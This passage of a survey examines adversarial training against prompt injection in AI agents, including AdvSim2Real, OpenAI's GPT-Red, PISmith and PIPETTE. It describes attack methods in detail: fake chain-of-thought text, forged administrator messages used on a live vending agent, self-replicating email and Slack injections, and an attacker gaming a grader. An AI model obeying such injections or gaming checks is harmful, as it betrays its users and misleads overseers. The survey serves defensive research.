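| 3 | Succeeded | Yes | Succeeded | No |
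| 4 | Succeeded | No | Failed | No |
| 5 | Succeeded | Yes | Failed | Yes |
| 6 | Failed | Yes | Failed | No |

Three of the five successful runs flipped, so the reward is 0.6 before the penalty. Run 4 earns no credit because the notice never appeared, and run 6 doesn't count because it had already failed.

A flip can still happen by chance, because two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the notice. The final tests compared separate runs with and without an attacker. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded without the attacker but failed with it, and in 5.5% the reverse happened. If chance causes about as many changes in each direction, nearly a fifth of the changes from success to failure may have had nothing to do with the attack.

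The injection can also affect the simulator and not the agent. In 13.4% of the flips in those tests, the agent took the same actions and only its final message changed. For example, after an injected warning, WebWorld responded to the submit button with a "Submission blocked" notice, which the agent reported. On a real website, a warning planted in a review or comment would not normally stop the form from working.

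### Mixing old attacks with clean tasks

In each round of Stage 2, the agent trains on a mix of about 50% new attacks, 25% attacks from earlier rounds and 25% tasks without attacks. The first round has no earlier attacks. The tasks without attacks let the agent practice ordinary work, including tasks it usually fails.

The system stores each old attack's task and injection but discards the runs and verdicts. The current agent faces the attack again, so the attack's difficulty is always measured against the current agent. An attack that the agent always resists has no effect on training, but it becomes useful again if the agent starts to forget how to resist it. ARLAS, from Wang and colleagues, instead keeps the earlier attackers, which can write new injections to suit each page.

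Under attack, the agent earns +1 for completing the task and usually −1 for failing, but a failure scores 0 if the attacker named a target action and the agent avoided it. Unlike in ARLAS, the agent can therefore learn something about resisting injections even from a task it never completes. However, such tasks have a difficulty multiplier of only 0.1, so they affect training little.

### Results in the simulator and the browser

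The benchmark has 150 form-filling tasks, such as working out an invoice total or finding the cheapest product that meets several conditions. They are separate from the training tasks, but 50 of them are close variants of eight others. Each page has two fields the agent must not change and two buttons it must not press.

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent against the three attackers saved during Stage 2 and against Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in training. They also tested some versions of the agent in a real Chromium browser, without attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The judge decided whether tasks were completed in the simulator (the first three columns), and a program checked the submitted form in the browser.

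| Agent | No attack | Trained attackers | Kimi-K3 | Real browser, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 | 25.6 |
| After Stage 1 | 79.3 | 54.3 | Not tested | 44.4 |
| After Stage 2 | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B, for comparison | 78.2 | 57.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures are averages over three test runs, or two for Kimi-K3, but each version of the agent was trained only once, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

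The final agent completed more tasks with and without attacks, so it did not become safer by abandoning tasks. It also matched a model more than twice its size. But it failed more than two-thirds of its tasks when Kimi-K3 attacked it, even though Kimi-K3 could add only one injection per run.

Kimi-K3 is probably the better test of whether the agent can resist an injection it reads, because the text Kimi-K3 asked for appeared on the page in 72% to 81% of runs. The trained attackers' exact text appeared in fewer than 0.5%. Their requests still had some effect, since the original agent completed far fewer tasks when they were present. WebWorld may have reworded the injections, or the requests may have changed the pages in other ways. The trained attackers had also learned to plan an injection from the starting page, but in the tests they chose one during the run.

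Kimi-K3 was a new attacker, but it did not train against the agent or learn from its failed attempts. A model that could practise against the finished agent might do better. The tests also measured only whether the agent completed its task, not whether it carried out the attacker's instructions, so the results can't be compared with the attack success rates of ARLAS or CoER. An agent that became confused and stopped would get the same score as one that pressed "Reset all".

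### Which stage made the agent more robust?

To see what Stage 1 contributed, Hashmi and colleagues also ran Stage 2 on the original model, with an untrained task writer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the simulator.

| Training | No attack | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 48.1 |
| Stage 1 only | 79.3 | 54.3 |
| Stage 2 only | 76.7 | 57.0 |
| Both stages | 81.3 | 57.5 |

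Hashmi and colleagues conclude that Stage 1 improves capability and Stage 2 improves robustness. Removing Stage 1 lowered clean completion by 4.7 points and completion under attack by 0.4 points, though the latter difference is too small to distinguish from chance. However, the two versions used different amounts of compute.

The division is less clear when the stages run separately. The Stage 1 agent never saw an injection during training, but its completion rate under attack still rose by 6.3 points, two-thirds of the full system's improvement. An agent that is better at filling in forms will complete more of them under attack even if injections distract it just as often. Adding Stage 2 raised completion under attack by another 3.1 points, about the same as the standard deviation across the Stage 1 agent's test runs (2.9 points).

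A better measure of resistance is how often an attack made the agent fail a task that it completed without one. By this measure, the trained attackers succeeded about 43% of the time against the original agent and about 36% against the final agent. The agent became more resistant, but by less than the rise from 48.1% to 57.5% might suggest.

The Stage 2-only agent also provides some evidence that robustness transfers to new attackers. It had trained against different attackers from those in the test but did about as well as the full system, which had trained against the test attackers. All the attackers came from the same base model and training method, so this is a modest form of transfer.

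It is unclear how much each stage helped against Kimi-K3, because nobody tested the Stage 1 agent against that attacker. After the first round of Stage 2, the agent already completed 29.7% of tasks against Kimi-K3, close to its final 30.7%. Its score against the trained attackers was then slightly lower than after Stage 1, so much of the improvement against Kimi-K3 may have come from better form-filling.

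### What transferred to the browser

For the browser test, Hashmi and colleagues turned the benchmark's starting pages into working web pages, so the agent saw live pages instead of WebWorld's predictions. Stage 1 raised its success rate from 25.6% to 44.4%, so the skills it learned in the simulator carried over to real software. The test still used the benchmark's own forms and did not include unfamiliar public websites.

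Hashmi and colleagues did not run the robustness-trained Stage 2 agent in the browser, and none of the browser pages contained injections. We therefore don't know whether the agent's resistance to attacks transfers to a real browser. Testing this seems feasible, since ARLAS already uses a program to insert injections into BrowserGym pages.

Most of the improvement in the browser came from the agent submitting the form more often. The share of runs in which it never did so fell from 16.2% to 2.0%, while the share with at least one wrong value fell only from 58.0% to 50.7%. On tasks that required finding the cheapest option that met every condition, no version of the agent passed in any of its 60 browser runs. In the simulator, the judge had accepted 40% to 58% of the runs on those tasks.

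### Where the simulator and judge went wrong

The Stage 1 agent completed 79.3% of tasks in the simulator but only 44.4% in the browser. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such gaps into four parts: what the agent observes, which actions work, how the environment responds and how the reward is calculated.

The reward explains some of the gap. When the same judge read the Stage 1 agent's browser runs, it accepted 49.8% of them, about five percentage points more than the program did. It never rejected a run that the program had passed. The judge also made arithmetic mistakes. During training, it accepted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. Hashmi and colleagues chose these examples to show that such mistakes occur, so we can't use them to estimate how common the mistakes are.

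Invalid actions explain little of the gap between results in WebWorld and in the real browser. WebWorld accepted some badly formatted commands that the browser rejected, but at most 2.9% of any version's browser runs failed for that reason alone. The agent also saw pages in a slightly different format in the browser. Much of the remaining gap may come from how WebWorld responds to actions, since it can display a value that the agent never entered. The tests don't separate these causes.

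An agent may learn to exploit errors like these. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with GRPO in a simulated version of WebShop and replayed its actions in the real WebShop program. False successes, which the simulator accepted but the real program rejected, rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 runs between the 30th and 75th updates. After 120 updates, the agent succeeded on 51.5% of real tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in the real program.

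AdvSim2Real's first stage shows no sign of the same trend. When Hashmi and colleagues matched simulator runs with browser runs on the same tasks, the share that succeeded only in the simulator fell from 51.8% to 36.4% during Stage 1, so the agent was learning more than how to exploit the simulator. Stage 2 has no comparable check, and both the attacker and the agent could have learned to exploit WebWorld's mistakes there.

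Mao and colleagues also found that some real practice can help. They trained an agent in the real program for 30 updates, then used the program for some tasks and the simulator for others. After 150 updates, the mixed versions succeeded on 64.5% to 68.5% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for training only in the real program and 56.5% for training only in the simulator. When they could check only a quarter of the simulated groups, choosing those whose GRPO advantages were most likely to change gave 61.0% success, versus 53.5% for choosing at random. AdvSim2Real could similarly replay some of its success flips in a browser, where a notice that only changes WebWorld's predictions would have no effect.

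## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a frontier laboratory

AdvSim2Real trained a four-billion-parameter model to fill in forms. In July 2026, OpenAI described a self-play run that started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and covered email, web browsing, coding and computer use. The run produced GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released the same month.

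GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Some are indirect, like the instruction hidden in the hotel review. Others are direct, where a chatbot's user tries to override the developer's rules, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, but less. The distinction between direct and indirect injections matters because OpenAI's test results for the two are very different.

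### What the attacker can see and change

The attacker in *GPT-Red* can edit one tool response or a small set of ordinary files. If the agent searches the web, for example, the attacker can replace a single search result. It can't change how the search tool works or edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent. AgentSafeEvo's attacker controls much more, because it rewrites the request, the tools and their replies.

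GPT-Red has realistic control over the agent's surroundings, but it knows more than a real attacker normally would. Before writing an attack, it usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the response or file it may edit. It also gets a limited number of practice runs against the defender. After a practice run, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, often with the probability the defender gave to each token. An attacker who posts a hotel review would not know what the user had asked and would not normally see those probabilities.

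Programs and language models check that each attack stays within the rules. For instance, an attack may have to match the format of the tool response it replaces or stay under a length limit. Jailbreaks have to pass two further checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

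### Practising before the real attempt

GPT-Red is itself an agent. It has a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool for testing attacks on the defender. It saves a draft attack to a file and passes the file to the tool, which inserts the attack in the right place, runs the defender and returns the result with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and test it again. It submits a final version when it decides the draft is good enough or runs out of time.

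In one direct-injection task, the defender had to find the first car brand in the user's message. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five versions of an attack five times each. Each version presented the first brand as part of a database record so that the defender would skip it and choose the second. Four versions worked every time and the other worked once. GPT-Red submitted one of those four. In another task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

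To measure how much this kind of search helps, OpenAI's researchers tested a frozen attacker under two conditions with the same number of queries. It either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Success rose with more queries in both conditions, but the advantage of seeing earlier results grew with the number of queries.

Search probably also makes self-play easier to train. If each draft has a 5% chance of working, an attacker that can test twenty independent drafts has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 5% for an attacker that submits its first draft. A draft that worked in testing may fail when the defender runs again, but the attacker should still have many more successes to learn from.

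OpenAI had earlier used a similar idea for its Atlas browser. CyberScoop reported that the company trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and let it send injections to a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would react.

### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

ARLAS used an existing collection of web tasks, and AgentSafeEvo had a language model invent tasks. OpenAI converted tasks from the large stock it already had for training its models to be useful into adversarial ones. An ordinary task pauses when the agent is about to read an outside source, the attacker edits that source, and the task continues. The adversarial tasks therefore cover much the same range as the work GPT-5.6 was learning to do.

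The text tasks for indirect injection come from four domains:

- Browsing, where the attacker edits the text of one website.
- Connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, where it edits an email or the description of an event.
- Function calling, where it replaces the output of one tool that a developer has defined.
- Coding, where it edits selected files or the output of a tool.

GPT-Red can also hide instructions in images, which it makes with OpenAI's image generator. In computer-use tasks, it can change a limited part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a comment. In document tasks, it can replace an image only if the new one preserves the facts the agent needs. One attack was a convincing coffee shop receipt whose design included a web address for sending stolen data.

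### The seven-step loop

The attacker and the defenders all start out as models that already reason well. Each round of training then goes like this:

1. Training picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
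3. The attacker practises against the defender and submits a final attack. Training discards the practice runs.
4. Checks decide whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The final attack goes into the defender's unfinished run, and the defender carries on from there.
6. Training calculates the rewards for that type of task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

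*GPT-Red* doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm in step 7 or describe a group size, a baseline or a KL penalty. The algorithm may or may not be GRPO, so the results can't settle the disagreement between the AdvGame and AdvGRPO teams over whether GRPO is stable enough for self-play.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. For indirect injections, the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal with a valid attack, and the defender is rewarded for ignoring the injection and completing the user's task. As in ARLAS, both players can therefore fail, and the defender can't do well by refusing to act. The paper doesn't give the reward values, so it is unclear how heavily a hijacking counts compared with an unfinished task.

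Direct injections often have symmetric rewards, because a program can check whether the defender broke its rules. Attackers learned to exploit weaknesses in these programs. One set of rules banned Unicode symbols, so an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted that answer as a violation. The paper describes such tricks as common. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer is to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

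### How attack and defence developed

OpenAI's researchers studied training stability in smaller runs, which used only direct injections. The attacker was an internal model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a strategy that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. But the defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily, and later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender. These two results suggest that the swings weren't a sign of the cyclic learning that ARLAS was designed to prevent, in which old attacks start working again.

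The attacks also became more sophisticated. Early ones told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later in training, the attacker learned to imitate the defender's written reasoning, so that the defender mistook the planted text for its own earlier reasoning and acted on it. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack. Other researchers independently discovered the same weakness at around the same time.

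The researchers then trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model with a prompt, a frozen model that could also practise on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender in self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the paper's most direct evidence that training the attacker helps the defender. However, neither frozen attacker had learned to attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two players need to learn at the same time. A defender might do just as well against a frozen attacker that had already been through self-play, which is closer to how GPT-5.6 was trained.

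### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Training only the attacker had a similar effect. The attacker became good at beating the opponent it trained against, but did worse against others and was more likely to repeat itself.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, each robust to different kinds of attack. If one defender is vulnerable to fake reasoning and another to false claims of authority, a single trick won't beat both, so the attacker has to find each one's weakness. The many defenders are mainly there to keep the attacks varied, whereas ARLAS keeps many attackers to protect its agent from forgetting.

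In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks worked on some defenders but not others, so the attacker had tailored them to its targets. The experiment didn't compare this attacker with one trained against a single defender, and the claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is based on reading them, not on measuring their diversity. Training against more defenders probably reduces mode collapse, but it isn't clear by how much.

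For the final run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used GPT-5.5 and earlier models as defenders. It also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay honest and remain good at coding and following instructions.

### What OpenAI discloses about compute

The final run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The paper calls it the largest safety training run ever documented, but doesn't give the number of GPUs, the training time or the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated testing, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, but that was for a search, separate from GPT-Red, for jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests.

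OpenAI hasn't published results for GPT-Red at different compute budgets, so we can't tell how the defenders' robustness grows with compute. The method uses a lot of compute partly because one attack can involve many practice runs of a large defender, and none of those runs trains the defender.

### GPT-5.6 was not GPT-Red's opponent

GPT-Red had finished training before it generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*. GPT-5.6 learned from those attacks alongside its other training tasks, and GPT-Red did not adapt in response. In the terms used for the other systems, this was static adversarial training, with attacks from a model trained through self-play.

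GPT-5.6's results are therefore evidence that self-play can produce an attacker worth learning from, but they don't show what would happen if a production model and its attacker trained together. CoER's final imitation stage follows a similar order.

Over several releases, the process looks more like self-play. OpenAI has been training increasingly strong attackers and using them on its production models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. It later trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI expects that training against more robust models will improve the next attacker, and calls this process a flywheel for safety.

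Separating the attacker from the defender also means OpenAI never has to release a model that has learned to write attacks. The AdvGame team objected to shared-weight self-play partly because it trains the released model to write them.

### GPT-Red in new scenarios

GPT-Red's skill at attacking transferred well to scenarios and attacker goals that were different from those in its training. OpenAI tested this by recreating the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents with indirect injections. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

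Some of that gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better with the testing tool. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models had made the same number of queries, so its training helped too. The paper adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

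GPT-Red also had to work in an unfamiliar harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten tasks that involved stealing data. It could choose which task to work on next and apply what it had learned from the others. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Each attacker had three runs, and the tasks were OpenAI's own.

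For a test on a live system, the researchers chose Vendy, an agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a close simulation of the real system. It had three goals: reduce the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, make Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

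GPT-Red refined its attack in the simulation and then used it on the real Vendy, where it achieved all three goals by adding false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement. None of the academic systems has had a comparable test on a live agent. However, this test covered only one agent, and most real attackers would not have such a good simulation.

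### GPT-5.6 against attacks it had not seen

OpenAI kept several kinds of attack and task out of GPT-5.6's training. It measured how often GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back all the adversarial coding tasks and one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search. The table gives the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted.

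| Test | What was new | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, held-out datasets and coding | Stronger attacks, new tasks or a new domain | Over 50%, up to 89% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Scenarios, with an attacker that could practise | Over 96% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Attacks written by people | 100% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Held-out tasks | 99.95% |

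The coding result is the closest to transfer to a new environment, because GPT-5.6 had learned nothing about injections from coding tasks. Coding itself was surely familiar, but the model had to apply what it had learned about injections from email and web pages. It was more robust than OpenAI's earlier models on this test and all the others, but the attacker's success rate of up to nearly half is still high.

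The human attacks were a much easier test. People had written them for older models, and nobody could revise them for GPT-5.6. The grader counted one as successful, but OpenAI's researchers inspected it and found that it had failed.

The competition scenarios are the best internal test of an adaptive attacker because GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 and change its approach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI tested the models without the extra safeguards in its products, so the same attacks would probably work less often against those products.

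We can't compare these figures with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one successful attack, while the 3.77% is the share of individual attempts that worked. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are harder than others, but a low rate per attempt can still mean a much higher risk from a persistent attacker. OpenAI also reports GPT-Red's success rate per attempt, which fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

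### Why direct injections fail so much more often

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but indirect injections from some held-out sets succeed nearly half the time. The difference has several causes.

The main one is how OpenAI chose the attacks. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the weak ones, while one of the held-out sets contains only attacks that had already proved strong. The direct tests show the same effect. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks from an attacker that specialised in them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Its 4.1% failure rate was still about 80 times as high as 0.05%.

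Indirect injections are also harder to resist. When a chatbot faces a direct injection, the user's message conflicts with a clear rule from the developer. But an agent comparing hotels can't ignore guest reviews that may contain an injection, because it needs the information in them. It has to use some of the text and ignore the rest, often over many steps and with tools that can do damage.

Finally, the paper and the system card use different grading. Some of the paper's tests include mislabelled or ambiguous cases, which can prevent any model from scoring 100%. For the direct tests in the system card, OpenAI improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit. This made tricks like asking for an answer in Chinese less effective, which would lower the attacker's success rate even if the defender stayed the same.

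### Did the training cause the improvement?

OpenAI uses GPT-5.1 as the "before" model in several comparisons because it had learned to put a developer's instructions above a user's but had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. However, GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The sharp improvement on fake chain-of-thought attacks probably comes from this training, since an early version of GPT-Red discovered them and OpenAI then trained its models to resist them. It is less clear how much the training contributed to the general improvement.

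OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer by losing general abilities or refusing more legitimate requests. It reports in the announcement that neither happened, but gives no figures. Some versions of both MAGIC and AdvGRPO became more robust by refusing more harmless requests, so the figures would have been useful.

The robustness did not extend to jailbreaks that develop over several turns. In tests with these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had relatively little practice with jailbreaks and long conversations, so training against injections apparently did not help much with those.

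A later test found a weakness closer to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a browsing task in which the agent could find a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve access it had no authority to grant. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to normal use. It is still far above the 3.77% for GPT-Red's injections, though in both cases the agent was obeying instructions written by a third party. An agent that has learned to distrust emails and web pages may still trust what looks like a message from another agent.

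### Later models and an outside test

OpenAI's later documents add unevenly to this evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August version of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, reports only an older test of injections in connected services. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score, but so had GPT-5.5 Instant, so the test can no longer show an improvement.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also trained against an automated attacker. OpenAI's card for the model includes a test by Gray Swan, one of the developers of AgentHarm. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier in 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The table gives both results in percent.

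| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 8.5 |

Both tests show a clear improvement, but GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18 and Gray Swan's by a factor of only about 3. The difference in what the columns measure doesn't explain this gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's rates would be about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a factor of 3.5.

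The most likely explanation is that Astra trained against the same family of attackers that OpenAI used to test it. CoER's agent likewise did much better against its own attackers than against an outside one. Gray Swan's test is therefore better evidence of how far the robustness transfers, though it used a fixed set of attacks that predated Astra's release. Astra also had safeguards enabled during that test, which may account for part of the improvement.

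Astra's result doesn't hold for every model of its generation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections is about 14 times Astra's and not much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

No outside group appears to have reproduced GPT-Red's training, which would require OpenAI's models, its training tasks and a great deal of compute. An independent laboratory could still learn something from a smaller experiment. It could train a new attacker against a finished GPT model, with the same opportunity to practise that GPT-Red had, and report how many scenarios the attacker broke within a fixed number of attempts.

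### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of self-replicating prompt injections, which make an agent pass the injection on to other agents, as a computer worm spreads between machines. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report in a Chinese trade publication, OpenAI found them in June while using its red-teaming agent in training GPT-5.6.

In the simplest attack, a user asks an agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to write in another language and include the whole message in the reply. The agent complies, so its reply carries the same instruction to the next reader. A second attack uses a false system warning in a dataset to make the agent delete a report and copy the attack into a file. A third leads the agent through a series of seemingly relevant Slack messages until it is working for the attacker and forwards the injected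 message.

The attacks occurred only in simulations, and *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. The vulnerable agents were based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, so the examples don't show whether GPT-5.6 would have followed the injected instructions.

The idea of replication came from OpenAI rather than the attacker. OpenAI had added a goal that required the injection to make the agent repeat it somewhere others could read. In GPT-Red's training generally, people choose the goals and the attacker looks for new ways to achieve them. This is a limitation, because a defender may get little practice against a type of harm that nobody thought to include. OpenAI now gives its attackers self-replication as one of their goals, and expects future models to resist it better as a result.

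A model trained in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file attacks. GPT-5.5 found the Slack attack while working in OpenAI's coding harness, so a capable model with good tools can discover complex injections without being trained as an attacker.

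## PIPETTE and PISmith: when the attacker repeats itself

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to stop it repeating one kind of attack. Two academic systems from 2026 address the same problem with a single target. PISmith, from Pennsylvania State University (March), changes GRPO so that an attacker can learn against a defence that blocks nearly every attack. PIPETTE, from the University of Waterloo and two other universities (November), rewards the attacker for finding new kinds of attack and then trains an agent on them. Both systems keep the target frozen while the attacker learns, so neither is self-play.

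### How GRPO narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and GRPO compares the attempts in groups of eight. About 92 in 100 groups then contain no successes and give no training signal. Seven or eight contain exactly one success, and fewer than 1 in 300 contain more. Over 800 attempts, the attacker therefore learns how to win almost entirely from seven or eight successful texts.

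Suppose the attacker knows two tricks, A and B, which work equally well. In one group of eight attempts, it tries each trick four times, and only one attempt succeeds, using A. The usual advantages for one success in eight are +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, so they add up to about +1.5 for A and about −1.5 for B. The update makes A more common and B rarer, although B is just as good.

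Over a very large number of groups, these pushes would cancel out. With only a few useful groups, chance can give A a lead. The attacker then tries A more often, so A supplies more of the later successes. Eventually the attacker may stop trying B, and then it can't learn that B works.

### PISmith: learning from very few successes

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained a small Qwen model to attack Meta-SecAlign. With standard GRPO, the attacker's average reward stayed near zero while its entropy, the randomness of its word choices, collapsed. It had settled on a narrow set of attacks before finding any that worked reliably. They also found that keeping the attacker's choices random was not enough, because the many failures still outweighed the few successes in the training updates.

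The usual remedies fit this situation badly. *DAPO*'s method of discarding silent groups would need about 13 groups to find one useful one at a 1% success rate. The KL penalty does favour randomness, but it also pulls the attacker back towards the original model, which doesn't know how to attack. PISmith drops the penalty and makes two changes:

- It adds a bonus for entropy, but only when entropy falls below a set level, since too much randomness produces gibberish. The bonus is ten times as strong when no attacks succeed as when half or more do.
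- It multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five when successes are rare. With one success in eight, the multiplier is 4, so the success gets +10.6 instead of +2.65, while the failures' advantages stay the same.

The multiplier can't help a group with no successes, because there is nothing to multiply. It also pushes the attacker harder towards whatever happened to work, which would worsen the narrowing without the entropy bonus. The results are consistent with this. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt against Meta-SecAlign on 13 sets of question-answering, document and code tasks.

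| Training | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 9 |
| Without the multiplier | 57 |
| Full PISmith | 87 |

PISmith learned from 100 examples and 15,000 queries to the target, the same number as standard GRPO. Testing it with ten attempts on each of 1,700 cases took another 17,000 queries. The search method TAP needed 82,110 queries for those cases and succeeded in 11% of them. PISmith's training takes the same number of queries however many cases are tested, so TAP, at about 48 queries per case, would need fewer queries in total for fewer than about 390 cases.

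Training on more varied tasks also helped the attacker. After training on AgentDojo's workplace tasks, PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts against an AgentDojo agent running GPT-5-nano. Adding coding tasks from AgentDyn to the training raised this to 52%.

PISmith reduces its entropy bonus once attacks start to work. This makes sense for testing a defence, where one reliable attack is enough to show a weakness, but a defender that trains on the attacks needs to see other weaknesses too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried entropy bonuses in AdvGRPO and found that random word choices don't guarantee this variety. They concluded that the attacker probably needs a reward for varied strategies, or instructions to use particular ones.

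### The experiment with more attacks and a weaker defender

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that also uses GRPO, on 560 combinations of user task and injected task from AgentDyn. Each attacker trained for 250 steps against a frozen agent, and the researchers saved every successful attack. They then trained the agent on each collection in two ways: by reinforcement learning, or by fine-tuning it to imitate what the original agent did when nobody attacked it.

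The test used 40 combinations from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. One was a fixed attack, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates for each trained agent. The last column covers attacks from PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
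|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, number of attacks | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number of attacks | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke 69% of the training combinations with Qwen at least once, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. Yet the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. The largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40, according to Zorz's article on this paper, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), in the security news site Help Net Security.

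The other three gaps are only one or two tasks, so the finding depends mostly on one comparison. That finding also comes from comparing two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that either was easier to hijack than an untrained one. PIPETTE's collection was the largest and produced the safest agents, so a larger collection isn't harmful in itself.

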